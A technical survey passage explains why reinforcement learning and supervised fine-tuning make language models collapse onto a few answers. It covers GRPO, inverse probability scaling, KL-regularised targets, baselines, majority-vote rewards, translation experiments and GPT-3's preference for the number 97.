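The early leader does not always win, although Sinha and colleagues say that the initial products of probability and advantage (reward minus average reward) decide which outcome does. Suppose three outcomes earn 1, 0.9 and 0 and have probabilities of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. The average reward is 0.73, so the products for the best two are 0.027 and 0.119, and the second-best outcome extends its lead. But as the worst outcome's probability approaches zero, the average reward rises above 0.9. The second-best outcome then has a negative advantage, and the best one starts to catch up. A training run might still stop before that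 happens.

### The part played by the learning rule

Sinha and colleagues attribute collapse to the objective and say that it occurs regardless of the optimisation algorithm. The natural policy gradient is a counterexample, because it divides by the sampled token's probability, which cancels the p_c in the average. The average logit change becomes η(r_c − r̄), so the log-ratio of two outcomes changes by η(r_i − r_j). Equally good outcomes therefore keep their ratio, and the good outcomes in the example stay at five to three, finishing at 0.625 and 0.375.

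The paper's abstract states this second law, in which the log-ratio moves in proportion to the reward difference. This law doesn't match the paper's own theorem, and under it the ratio between the probabilities of two outcomes with equal rewards would never change.

Huang and colleagues reach a similar result without reference to logits. They consider the distribution that best trades off higher average reward against distance from the current model, assuming training could choose any distribution. Moving to this distribution multiplies the probabilities of all answers with the same reward by the same factor. The objective therefore does not change the relative probabilities of equally good answers, and the drift in the table comes from plain gradient steps on softmax logits.

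These results describe average updates, but real updates use finite samples, and chance can also drive the probabilities of equally good outcomes apart. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) considers K equally good options and one bad one. It proves that, with probability 1, sampled REINFORCE with small enough steps ends up choosing only one of the good options.

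### Inverse probability scaling

Sinha and colleagues propose a remedy called inverse probability scaling, which divides each outcome's reward by the model's current probability of producing it. The training program treats that probability as a fixed number when it computes the gradient. If the model produces one outcome a tenth as often as another equally good one, the rarer outcome receives ten times the reward each time it appears.

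On average the two effects cancel. The probability of drawing outcome i, times its scaled reward r_i/p_i, is just r_i. With R as the sum of all the rewards, the average logit change is

η(r_i − p_i R)

This is zero when p_i = r_i / R, which makes each outcome's probability proportional to its reward. Sinha and colleagues prove that the average dynamics converge to this point if no reward is negative and at least one is positive.

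The same expression equals ηR(q − p), where q_i = r_i / R. This is R times the average cross-entropy step on a dataset in which outcomes appear in proportion to their rewards. In the four-token example R is 2, so inverse probability scaling takes twice the cross-entropy step in the first table. The method samples outcomes from the model, as REINFORCE does, but has the same fixed point as data matching, p = q.

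That fixed point works well when rewards are 0 or 1, because all right answers become equally likely and the probability of wrong ones falls to zero. It works less well for graded rewards, because an answer that earns half the top reward is still half as likely as the best one. A thousand poor answers with a reward of 0.01 each would together be ten times as likely as one excellent answer with a reward of 1.

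A language model cannot easily compute the total probability of an outcome that many different texts can express. IPS-GRPO, the version for language models, estimates this probability as the outcome's share of the G answers sampled for a prompt, then divides each answer's reward by that share. In a group of 16, the reward for an outcome that appears once is multiplied by 16, while an outcome that appears eight times has each copy's reward multiplied by 2. If the original rewards are equal, both outcomes receive the same total reward before GRPO subtracts the group average. To limit the multipliers, the method never divides by less than a minimum share ε.

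The estimate gives no credit to an outcome that does not appear. Without the limit ε, the average credit for an outcome is its reward times the chance that it appears at least once, 1 − (1 − p)^G. For G = 16, this chance is nearly 1 for an outcome with probability 0.5 and about 0.15 for one with probability 0.01. If their rewards are equal, the common outcome therefore gets about seven times the credit of the rare one, compared with fifty times under ordinary rewards.

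Sinha and colleagues first tested IPS-GRPO on a grid where a program moves step by step and earns a reward for the square on which it stops. The two-dimensional grid has four equally good regions. GRPO and FlowRL, which is meant to match the distribution of rewards, each concentrated on one region, although both had an entropy bonus to encourage exploration. The distance between the learned distribution and the reward-proportional target was 0.028 for each. IPS-GRPO found all four regions and reduced the distance to 0.003. In four dimensions, with sixteen good regions, the improvement was much smaller, from 0.00052 to 0.00037.

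A second grid had two final squares with the same reward, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7, so the first was more likely at first. GRPO reached both early in training but ended up at the 35-path square almost every time, while IPS-GRPO kept reaching both at similar rates. IPS-GRPO still ended up using only a few paths to each square, because its correction applies only to outcomes.

Sinha and colleagues trained a language model, Gemma-3 4B Instruct, on HypoSpace, a benchmark of problems with many valid answers. The model had to propose causal graphs that fit a set of observations, block structures that fit a view from above, and logical expressions that fit partial data. Any valid answer earned a reward of 1. The table gives the percentage of all valid answers that the trained model recovered when sampled repeatedly, averaged over five runs.

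| Method | Causal graphs | Block structures | Logical expressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| FlowRL | 12.8% | 26.9% | 10.7% |
| IPS-GRPO | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

These gains are large but depend on the settings. For causal graphs, recovery was only 17.6% with groups of four, close to ordinary GRPO. With a minimum share of 0.2, it was 43.9% for groups of 16 but 25.6% for groups of 32. The headline figure is the best of the fifteen combinations that Sinha and colleagues report.

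The third test used a small model that generates molecules as text. The reward combined predicted binding to a coronavirus protein, similarity to known drugs and whether a planning program could find a way to make the molecule. The baseline was REINVENT, an established reinforcement-learning method for this task. With 10,000 reward evaluations each, IPS-GRPO found 7,371 different molecules scoring above 0.80 and REINVENT found 5,695. Above 0.85, IPS-GRPO found 1,580 and REINVENT found 418.

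In a harder version that allowed only certain chemical reactions and 5,000 evaluations, the method found 1,478 molecules above 0.80 and the baseline found 1. The baseline mostly failed to find good answers, so this result is weak evidence about collapse among good ones. It is also less clear that the inverse scaling caused the gains, because if all the molecules in a batch are different, each has the same share and the method multiplies every reward by the same number.

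### What a KL penalty changes

Many reinforcement-learning systems for language models also penalise the model for moving away from a reference model, usually the version before reinforcement learning. They maximise

average reward − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the model being trained, π_ref is the reference model and β sets the strength of the penalty. Dymetman notes that some recent work on reasoning models, including DAPO, argues for dropping the penalty.

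The penalty gives REINFORCE a definite target. In the average step, it replaces each outcome's reward r_c with r_c − β log(p_c / π_ref,c), so an outcome loses reward if it has become more likely than it was in the reference model. The step is zero when this adjusted reward is the same for every outcome. Solving for the probabilities gives

π*(c) ∝ π_ref(c) exp(r_c / β)

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, examine what this target looks like by comparing two outcomes:

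log(π*(1) / π*(2)) = log(π_ref(1) / π_ref(2)) + (r_1 − r_2)/β

If the rewards are equal, the last term is zero and the outcomes keep the ratio they had in the reference model, whatever the value of β. In the four-token example, A and B would finish with probabilities of 0.625 and 0.375. Dang and colleagues prove the same result for their K equally good options. So if the reference model produces one correct answer a thousand times as often as another, the ideal trained model does too.

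Unequal rewards have a very different effect, because the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities grows exponentially with the reward gap divided by β, the penalty's strength. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a commonly used value, if two outcomes were equally likely in the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, one becomes e^100 (more than 10^43) times as likely as the other. A small and possibly meaningless difference in a reward model's scores for two good answers can therefore eliminate one of them.

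A larger β reduces this effect but also keeps more of the reference model's preferences. When the better outcome is the less likely one in the reference model, the two are equally likely in the target at

β = (r_2 − r_1) / (log π_ref(1) − log π_ref(2))

GX-Chen and colleagues tested this on a 100-token vocabulary with two groups of good tokens, whose rewards were 0.75 and 1. The formula predicted that the preference would switch at a β of about 0.132. In training, the lower-reward group was still more likely at 0.15, and the higher-reward group was more likely at 0.10.

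The title of their paper goes further than the equal-reward result supports. Keeping the reference model's skew among equally rewarded answers adds no diversity, but it doesn't remove any either, so such a target is collapsed among those answers only if the reference model already was.

### Why training can miss the KL target

In practice, models can collapse much further than their target. GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 at random and gave either answer a reward of 1 if it was in the right format. The target keeps the original model's proportions of the two answers. Across several values of β, the model ended up giving only one answer in all but one of the ordinary runs. That answer was usually 1, which the original model already favoured.

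A weak penalty acts slowly, as the three-outcome example shows. With the starting probabilities as the reference model and β = 0.001, the target ratio of the good outcomes is 1.67. Early in training, however, the error rate b is much larger than β, so the drift towards the more common outcome outweighs the penalty. With η = 0.1, the ratio climbs to roughly 9 over about 14,000 average updates before the penalty starts to bring it back, and the return takes tens of thousands more. A run that stops while the ratio is above 1.67 has lost diversity that the target would have kept.

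Dymetman reports the same kind of failure in a small sequence model trained with exact gradients, so sampling noise could not have caused it. The model was flexible enough to represent the target, but with a small β it still collapsed, because the steep early gain in correctness pushed it towards a few sequences. Starting from a model already trained with a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse.

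Some models cannot represent the target. In Dymetman's main experiment, a model generates three-token sequences from a vocabulary of three tokens, and a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. The model chooses the last token based only on the middle one, without access to the first. The easiest way to produce a correct sequence is to repeat one token throughout.

At β = 0.2, the trained model put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token, and at β = 0.1 it put 97% on one of them. The ideal target would have given about 49% to the six other right answers. Dymetman found a model of the same type that covered the right answers much better, but only about 39% of its output was correct, so a model with this limitation earns more reward by giving up variety.

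### Flattening the target

*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) identifies two ways in which reinforcement learning favours answers that were already common. The analysis assumes that training samples answers from the original model, gives each correct sample a reward of 1, and then moves to the KL-regularised optimum.

Because of selection bias, a common right answer is more likely than a rare one to be sampled and so to receive any reward. With 20 samples, a right answer with probability 0.50 is almost certain to appear, while one with probability 0.05 has a 36% chance of being missed. The optimum is then the same as if the missed answer were wrong.

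Reinforcement bias means that each right answer gains probability in proportion to what it already had, even if the sample includes every right answer. Common answers therefore gain more in absolute terms, but the update multiplies the probabilities of all right answers by the same factor, so their ratios don't change. Of the two effects, only selection bias makes the distribution over right answers more uneven than in the original model.

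Gai and colleagues counter both with differential smoothing, which subtracts γ log π_ref from each right answer's reward, giving rarer answers a larger bonus. At the optimum, a right answer's probability is proportional to π_ref raised to the power 1 − γ/β. If γ equals β, the power is zero and all right answers are equally likely. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the same flat target with MARA, which picks one likely, high-reward answer as an anchor and adjusts the rewards of the other good answers so that they have the anchor's probability at the optimum.

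Both methods apply the bonus only to good answers. Gai and colleagues found that giving it to every answer improved results on Countdown, a number puzzle with many solutions, but worsened them on MATH500, a mathematics benchmark whose problems have fewer solutions. Differential smoothing improved both pass@1 and pass@k over ordinary GRPO on every task they tried, with gains of up to 6.7% on problems from the 2024 AIME mathematics competition.

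With MARA, many runs of the "1 or 2" task produced both numbers about equally often and still earned nearly full reward. The benefit was smaller for open-ended questions, where GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with a reward model. Every ten answers included an average of 4.0 meaningfully different ones before training, 4.0 after GRPO, and 4.1 or 4.6 after the two versions of MARA. However, all the trained models gave less varied answers than the original when variety was measured by how similar the answers were in meaning.

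## Learning from few samples: bandit simulations and machine translation

The averages in the previous section weight every token by its probability. A real REINFORCE step uses only one or a few samples, and the next step samples from the updated probabilities. A chance run of one token therefore makes that token more likely to be sampled again.

This happens even when all rewards are equal. Suppose every token in the four-token example earns 1 and training uses no baseline. The average update is zero, but half of the draws give A and raise its probability by 0.018, while the other half give B, C or D and lower A's probability by 0.009 to 0.022. The probabilities therefore wander, and the equal rewards don't push them back toward their starting values.

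### Baselines with equal variance and different outcomes

Much of the theory about sampled updates concerns bandit problems, whose actions correspond to the tokens at a single position. Baselines are usually used to reduce the variance of the update, and Chung and colleagues tested whether this explains all of their effects. The variance is a quadratic function of the baseline, minimized at some value b*, so the baselines b* + ε and b* − ε give equal variance. If training differs between them, something other than variance must be the cause.

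Their main example has three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. The starting logits of 0, 3 and 5 give the best action a probability of 0.6%, the second-best 12% and the worst 88%. They ran the natural policy gradient, which divides each step by the sampled action's probability, 15 times with each baseline. With ε = +1/2, every run ended at the best action. With ε = −1/2, the policy became nearly deterministic much sooner, and some runs settled on the second-best action. Some runs with b* itself, the baseline that minimises variance, also settled on the second-best action.

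The two baselines give the weights different signs. A low baseline makes r − b positive for most actions, so training raises the probability of whichever action it has just drawn, even if it is a poor one. Chung and colleagues call this committal behaviour. A high baseline makes most weights negative, so training lowers the probability of the action it has just drawn and tries others. This is slower, but training is less likely to get stuck. In the three-action example, a baseline of 0.85 gives the best action a weight of 0.15 and the other two negative weights, so every draw favours the best action. Chung and colleagues prove that a baseline between the two highest rewards leads the natural gradient to the best action with probability 1 in this problem, while b* can lead it to an inferior one.

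A simpler test had two actions, with rewards of 1 and 0, and a fixed baseline of −1, so even the zero-reward action had a weight of +1. In 100 runs of 200 steps at each of three step sizes, 5%, 14% and 22% of the runs settled on the zero-reward action, with the highest rate at the largest step size.

The pattern also appeared in a problem with many states, a 10-by-10 grid of four rooms with the best goal in the furthest room and two lesser goals on the way. With lower baselines, the policy lost entropy faster and got stuck more often. With ε = −1, it ended up reaching no goal within the time limit. With higher baselines, it earned more reward but did not fully converge.

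### Natural and plain gradients near certainty

Under the natural gradient with positive weights, a program can, with probability greater than zero, draw the same inferior action at every step. Each draw adds at least a fixed amount to that action's logit, so as the draws repeat, the total probability of the other actions shrinks exponentially. The chance of never drawing another action is the product of the inferior action's probabilities at all the steps. Those probabilities approach 1 fast enough to keep the infinite product above zero.

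The plain softmax gradient raises the logit by ηw(1 − p_u), which shrinks as p_u approaches 1. The probability left for other actions then falls only like 1/t, where t is the number of draws. Because the sum of 1/t grows without limit, the infinite product of p_u over all draws is zero, and the program is certain to draw another action eventually.

Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, turn this argument into a general criterion. If the program draws only one action and the total probability of all other actions falls like 1/t^α after t draws, that action's committal rate is α. The rate is 1 for the plain gradient and infinite for the natural gradient. If the rate for an inferior action is above 1, the program has a positive chance of settling on that action. They also prove that a rule that learns only from its own draws cannot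 both reach the best action with probability 1 and shrink its shortfall in reward faster than 1/t.

*Small steps no more* (2025) proves that the plain gradient converges to the best action with probability 1 at any constant learning rate, without a baseline. The proof assumes that no two actions have the same average reward, and removing this assumption is still an open problem.

A training run could easily end before the guarantee matters. Chung and colleagues found that runs using the plain gradient and a negative baseline could also stay near an inferior action. With two actions that earn rewards of 1 and 0 and η = 0.1, the average update needs about 540 draws to raise the better action's probability from 1% to 50%, and about 5,100 draws if it starts at 0.1%.

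*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that the natural gradient also converges to the best action with probability 1 if we subtract the current average reward, known as the value baseline, from each sampled reward. Suppose an action with reward 0.7 has probability 0.99 and one with reward 1 has probability 0.01, so the average reward is 0.703. Without a baseline, drawing the inferior action raises its logit by about 0.71η. With the baseline, the same draw lowers it by 0.003η, so repeatedly drawing the action no longer makes it more likely.

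The variance of the updates is unbounded in either case. In this example, drawing the better action still raises its logit by 29.7η. Variance reduction therefore can't explain the improvement, which the paper attributes to less aggressive updates. If the rewards contain no noise, the average reward never falls from one update to the next. With noisy rewards, the proof also requires shrinking step sizes.

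The table summarises these results for problems with a single best action. The second row also assumes that all rewards are positive.

| Learning rule | Following the average update | Drawing one action per update |
|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax gradient, no baseline | Reaches the best action; shortfall shrinks like 1/t | Reaches the best action with probability 1 if no rewards tie |
| Natural gradient, no baseline | Reaches the best action; shortfall shrinks exponentially | Can settle on an inferior action |
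| Natural gradient, value baseline | Same as without a baseline | Reaches the best action with probability 1; shortfall shrinks like 1/t |

These guarantees rule out collapse onto a worse answer, but they don't protect an answer that is nearly as good as the best.

Chung and colleagues trace the failures to on-policy sampling, where a bad update produces worse samples, which lead to more bad updates. They prove that the natural gradient converges with any bounded baseline if the actions are sampled from a separate distribution that gives each one enough probability, and importance weights correct for the mismatch. Cross-entropy training avoids this loop because its training text is fixed.

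### The "wedding or party" example

Turner and Einhorn (2023) attribute mode collapse to the advantage itself in *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*. In their example, a model completes "We had a" with either "wedding", which gets a reward of 1, or "party", which gets 0.5. Both words start at 50% probability. After each draw, training adds the advantage to the drawn word's logit, then sets the estimate of the average reward to the reward just received.

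Drawing "wedding" first gives an advantage of 1 and raises its probability to 73%. The estimate is now 1, so drawing "party" gives an advantage of −0.5, which raises "wedding" to 82%. The estimate drops to 0.5, so the next "wedding" has an advantage of 0.5, which raises its probability to 88%. Each further switch between the two words pushes the probability of "wedding" closer to 100%, although the model has learned nothing new about either reward.

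The modified advantage, action-conditioned TD error (ACTDE), subtracts an estimate of the reward for the drawn word instead of an average over both words. The first draw of "wedding" raises its logit by 1, and later draws add nothing because the estimate is already correct. The first draw of "party" raises its logit by 0.5. After that, the logits stop changing, and the probability of "wedding" stays at 62%.

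This stopping point depends on how quickly the estimates change. If each update moves an estimate a fraction α of the way towards the observed reward, the advantages for a word add up to r/α. The final probabilities are then proportional to the starting ones multiplied by exp(r/α), which is the same form as the KL-regularised target, with α in place of β. With α = 0.1, "wedding" would end at 99.3%.

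Einhorn tried ACTDE on a very small transformer that played the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. The strategy that earned the most was a pure one, alternating between cooperation and defection. With PPO, the model immediately learned to alternate. With ACTDE, it alternated at first and then slowly drifted towards a mixture of the two moves, though results were inconsistent across ten runs. Turner and Einhorn thought the model might be moving towards equal probabilities regardless of reward.

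Commenters on the post disputed the diagnosis. One argued that the advantage is a fixed quantity for a given policy, and that the swings come from estimating the average reward with a learning rate of 1. Another attributed the collapse to exploration, since training updates greedily on what has been sampled so far. Turner replied that ACTDE converges even with a constant learning rate, so the swings did cause the collapse in this example.

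A calculation supports the commenters. Let p be the probability of "wedding", and replace the swinging estimate with the exact average reward, 0.5 + 0.5p. "Wedding" then has an advantage of 0.5(1 − p) and "party" has −0.5p, so the log-odds of "wedding" grow by p(1 − p) per draw on average. With the swinging estimate, only switches between the words change the logits, and when p changes slowly these also add p(1 − p) per draw on average. In both cases p rises toward 1 because "wedding" has the higher reward. ACTDE changes the outcome because its baseline depends on the drawn word, which changes the average update and therefore the objective. Turner later thought that reinforcement learning from human feedback was less responsible for mode collapse in language models than he had believed when he wrote most of the post.

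### Genetic drift and urns as models of GRPO

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) sorts the answers that GRPO samples into recurring ways of solving a problem and compares training to evolution. The average update acts like natural selection, favouring solutions with above-average reward. Because each group of sampled answers is limited in size, training also has an equivalent of genetic drift, in which a variant spreads through a small population by chance without being fitter.

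The random part of the update shrinks in proportion to 1/√G, where G is the group size. Suppose a model uses each of two correct methods half the time. A split one standard deviation from even is 10 to 6 (about 63% to 37%) in a group of 16, but 36 to 28 (about 56% to 44%) in a group of 64.

The split affects training only if the group also contains a wrong answer. If all 16 answers are correct, the rewards are equal and GRPO makes no update. If one is wrong, each correct answer has a weight of 0.26 and the wrong one has −3.87, so a 10-to-5 split gives the first method twice the total weight of the second. About 28% of groups contain both right and wrong answers when the error rate is 2%, but fewer than 2% do when it is 0.1%, so drift among correct answers slows as the model improves. REINFORCE with a constant reward and no baseline doesn't slow in this way, because every draw still has a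 positive weight.

Rad and colleagues describe the noise with the Wright–Fisher model from population genetics, in which the variance of a variant's share p is proportional to p(1 − p). Natural-gradient steps produce exactly this noise, but plain logit steps produce much less when one option is nearly certain. With two options at 99% and 1%, the random change in probability is about fifty times smaller with plain logit steps than with natural-gradient steps. A rare variant in the Wright–Fisher model can also die out, whereas softmax probabilities can become tiny but never reach zero.

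Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) use a different analogy, the Pólya urn, in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*. Someone repeatedly draws a ball from an urn and puts it back with another of the same colour, so early luck changes the odds of every later draw. In the paper's simulation, three correct outputs started out equally likely, and GRPO collapsed onto an arbitrary one of them.

The urn model explains why the probabilities become unequal better than it explains why they collapse onto one option. If a standard urn starts with one red and one blue ball, the final share of red is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, and neither colour takes over completely. Each new ball changes the mixture less than the one before, because the urn already holds more balls. GRPO's steps don't shrink in this way as long as groups still contain both right and wrong answers.

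Lochab and colleagues also argue that collapse becomes irreversible once a correct answer's probability falls far below 1/K, where K is the number of answers sampled in each group. For example, an answer with probability 0.001 has a 1.6% chance of appearing in a group of 16. They add that unsampled answers lose probability to sampled ones.

That last step is not always true. The advantages in a GRPO group sum to zero, so the −p terms in the logit formula cancel, and the logits of absent answers stay the same. An absent answer loses probability only if the rewarded answers in the group are, on average, more probable than the penalised ones. Suppose a wrong answer has probability 0.6 and two correct ones have 0.2 and 0.05. If a group contains ten copies of the wrong answer and six of the first correct one, the absent correct answer's probability rises by about 2% at η = 0.1, from 0.05 to 0.051.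 Absent answers start to lose probability once training has made the sampled correct answers more probable than the wrong ones.

Lochab and colleagues counter the imbalance by shifting weight towards the correct answers in a group that the model is less likely to generate, while keeping GRPO's total weight on the group's correct answers the same. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's average pass@64 over five mathematics benchmarks from 68.4% to 73.2% and left pass@1 almost unchanged at 34%. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, pass@64 rose from 74.8% to 78.3%, but pass@1 fell from 41.8% to 39.7%.

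### When the reward is agreement with the majority

Some methods train without an answer key by sampling several answers to a problem and rewarding those that match the most common one. The average update then favours whichever answer is already most probable, so this effect does not depend on luck in sampling.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, works this out for a problem with two possible answers and groups of three samples. If one answer has probability p, the average REINFORCE update to its logit is proportional to

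F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

GRPO gives the same expression multiplied by √2. The expression is positive when an answer's probability is above one half and negative when it is below, so an answer at 60% becomes more likely and one at 40% less likely, regardless of which is correct. With an answer key, the corresponding expression for the correct answer is p(1 − p), which is never negative.

Collapse of this kind is hard to undo. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) notes that GRPO stops updating a model once the model gives only one answer. Just before that point, an occasional different answer is always in the minority, so it receives a negative advantage. In a group of 16, a single different answer has an advantage of −3.87, even if it is the only correct one.

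The collapse can also spread across problems, until a model gives the same answer to all of them. Ding cites earlier experiments in which training was stable with up to 128 problems but failed in this way with 512 or more. He argues that with N problems, each supplies only 1/N of the training signal for its own answer, while parameters that affect every answer collect the signal from all of them. If half the problems lean towards one answer and half towards the other, the shared signals cancel at first. A small chance imbalance then grows while the problems remain undecided, which in his model means that the preferred answer has a probability below about 79%. With more problems, each takes longer to decide, so the imbalance has more time to grow.

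In Ding's simulations, collapse began when

λ²N ln(F* / F₀)

exceeded about 2.6. Here λ is the strength of the shared effect on each answer, F₀ is the starting value of F, and F* = 0.096 is its maximum. If the preferred answers start at 62% and λ = 0.1, this puts the limit at about 500 problems, and doubling λ reduces it to about 126.

A small transformer behaved broadly the same way. Removing the shared direction from its output layer prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. The theory predicted individual runs less well. Forecasts based on the network's initial state ranked the runs by risk, but were no more accurate than always predicting collapse.

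A bonus for rare answers can keep a model from collapsing onto one answer. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) calculate that for groups of G samples the bonus needs a coefficient above 1/ln(G − 1), or about 0.37 for a group of 16, if training adds the bonus to the reward before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The coefficient needs to be two to three times as large if training adds the bonus after that division. Near collapse, the rewards in a group hardly vary, so the division magnifies the majority reward but not a bonus added later.

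With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500, a bonus added before the division prevented collapse, kept more correct answers among the samples and raised pass@32. But it lowered pass@1, because the model no longer concentrated on its majority answer. Hwang and Hwang also prove that exploration preserves the ranking of answers if it treats them all alike. Such exploration can keep a correct minority answer available for a later check, but can't make it the majority answer.

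### A dispute over machine translation

Before GRPO was introduced, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) asked whether policy gradients mainly reinforce outputs that a language model already gives high probability. They raised the question in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, at a time when researchers were training translation systems with cross-entropy and then REINFORCE. They argued that a few samples per position would nearly always be tokens that were already likely, so these would gain probability first, even if a better token was less likely. They called the result the peakiness effect.

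The first simulation covered a single position with a vocabulary of 30,715 tokens and took its starting logits from a trained translation model. One target token earned a reward of 2, the ten tokens that started out most likely earned 1, and all others earned 0. Within 100,000 steps, the target became the most probable token only if it had started in second place. When it started below fourth place, its probability hardly rose even after a million steps. Meanwhile, entropy fell from about 3 to 0.001. These conditions were favourable, since the step size of 0.1 was far larger than usual in translation and the rewards contained no noise.

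They also took a single step with a constant reward of 1 from each of 10,000 starting distributions. Most steps raised the probability of the top token. This is consistent with an average update of zero, because a token with a probability above one half gains a little on most draws and loses more on each of the rest.

In a full German-to-English system, the reward was BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a reference translation. Reinforcement learning raised BLEU from 30.31 to 30.73, and average entropy fell from 3.45 to 2.82. A constant reward of 1 raised BLEU almost as much, to 30.72, so Choshen and colleagues concluded that much of the apparent benefit might come from sharper distributions and have little to do with the reward. They also looked at the positions where the original model didn't rank the reference token first. At about half of these, the token was outside the top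 three, and the simulations suggested that tokens ranked that low would gain little probability.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, objected that these experiments left out standard tools. They added a baseline, rescaled the rewards to include negative values, and varied the sampling temperature, which controls how often unlikely tokens are sampled. They also compared a model that had already trained on the kind of text used in reinforcement learning with one from a different domain, which had more to learn. They ran each reinforcement-learning experiment three times.

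The table gives BLEU scores from a search over five candidate translations at a time, and the relative increase in the top token's average probability. Minimum risk training is a related method that compares several samples for each sentence, here five.

| Training after the original model | BLEU, same domain | Rise in top token | BLEU, new domain | Rise in top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.12 | – | 20.35 | – |
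| REINFORCE, constant reward | 34.13 | 1% | 20.35 | 115% |
| REINFORCE, BLEU reward | 34.24 | 25% | 22.62 | 89% |
| REINFORCE, BLEU reward and baseline | 34.40 | 28% | 24.53 | 95% |
| Minimum risk training | 34.68 | 33% | 27.08 | 104% |
| Cross-entropy on the model's own translations | – | – | 20.35 | 99% |
| Cross-entropy on reference translations | – | – | 29.38 | 25% |

In the same domain, there was little left to learn and all the gains were small, as they were for Choshen and colleagues. In the new domain, informative rewards brought large gains. A constant reward brought no gain there, even though it made the top token more dominant than any other method did, so sharper distributions alone don't explain the improvement. Kiegeland and Kreutzer report that constant rewards made translations worse at the usual learning rate, so the score probably stayed at 20.35 because the best checkpoint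 was kept.

In the new domain, sampling at a temperature of 1.2 limited the rise in the top token to 79%, compared with 95% at 0.8, but it also gave a lower BLEU score (21.58 compared with 23.82). A higher temperature moved more reference tokens out of the lowest ranks, as did a baseline. Low-ranked tokens can therefore rise, although the simulations by Choshen and colleagues had suggested that this would take an impractical number of steps.

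Both studies found that REINFORCE concentrated probability on the top token. Neither shows that good translations disappeared, because each sentence had only one reference, so a valid translation with different wording counted as an error. The last two rows of the table compare the effects of different token sources more directly, since both use cross-entropy. Training on reference translations raised BLEU by 9 points and the top token's probability by 25%. Training on the model's own translations nearly doubled the top token's probability and left BLEU unchanged. This second kind of training is equivalent to REINFORCE with a constant reward if the translations are sampled from the current model.

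## GPT-3's favourite random number: collapse from supervised fine-tuning

In the translation experiments, cross-entropy training on a model's own output nearly doubled the top token's probability. Cross-entropy training, partly on model-written text, also caused a much-discussed case of mode collapse in GPT-3, the OpenAI model family that preceded ChatGPT. The researcher who described this case thought at first that reinforcement learning had caused it.

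### The integer 97

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (Janus, Conjecture, 2022) compared the GPT-3 models davinci, which was only pretrained, and text-davinci-002, which was further trained to follow instructions. The prompt asked for a random integer between 0 and 100 and supplied the start of the answer, so the next token had to be the number.

If a model chose evenly, each integer would have a probability of about 1%. Davinci came fairly close to this, with 42 slightly more likely than the rest, but text-davinci-002 gave 97 a much higher probability than other numbers. With other prompts, its most likely number was usually 97, 33 or 42, with a probability between roughly 10% and 70%. When the prompt presented the number as the roll of a fair die, the highest number was the most likely. A prompt that imitated a Python program produced a fairly flat distribution, so the model could still give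 varied numbers in some contexts.

Fine-tuning appears to have done more than lower the model's effective temperature, which was the explanation some readers suggested. Dividing every logit by the temperature before applying softmax makes the distribution sharper or flatter but never changes the ranking of tokens, and the two models' rankings of the integers appeared uncorrelated. Janus also raised the temperature on another prompt, "are bugs real?", which text-davinci-002 nearly always answered by explaining that there is no one answer. A temperature of 1.4 made little difference, and 1.9 soon produced nonsense.

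A made-up example shows why a higher temperature may not help. Suppose one token has a probability of 99.4%, five reasonable alternatives have 0.1% each, and 50,000 unsuitable tokens share the remaining 0.1%. A temperature of 1.4 raises the alternatives' total from 0.5% to 3%. At 1.9, their total is only 2.4%, because the unsuitable tokens now have 80%.

The post's original title attributed the collapse to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Janus changed the title and added a correction after learning from several sources that OpenAI had not used RLHF for text-davinci-002. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* describes the method as supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and highly scored model samples. Every update therefore had a positive weight, and the model was not trained on text it generated during training, so collapse can happen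 without penalties or on-policy sampling.

### The comparison with text-davinci-003

OpenAI did use RLHF for the next model, text-davinci-003, training it with PPO against a reward model. In *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023), researchers at Conjecture gave this model the original prompt, and its answers did not concentrate on 97. They also compared the entropy of the models' next-token distributions on four prompts, and found that the base model's entropy was not consistently higher.

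The measurements had two limits. First, OpenAI's interface revealed the probabilities of only some tokens, so the researchers calculated an upper bound on the entropy by assuming that the remaining probability was spread evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. If 10% was unreported and the vocabulary had 50,000 tokens, the unreported part could add about 1.3 nats, compared with a total of 4.6 nats for an even choice among 101 integers. Second, the researchers started with the wrong base model, davinci, which had the lowest entropy of all on one prompt. Commenters pointed out that both later models came from code-davinci-002, which showed no such striking result.

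The researchers suggested that RLHF's KL penalty had kept text-davinci-003 close to its starting distribution, whereas ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty. They also doubted that text-davinci-002 had collapsed because it was trained on samples from RLHF models, since text-davinci-003 did not show the same collapse. This argument is weak because text-davinci-003 is newer and cannot have written those samples. The comparison shows that supervised fine-tuning can collapse a model on a prompt where an RLHF model stays varied, but not which method usually causes more collapse, since it covers only one model of each kind and their training data is undisclosed.

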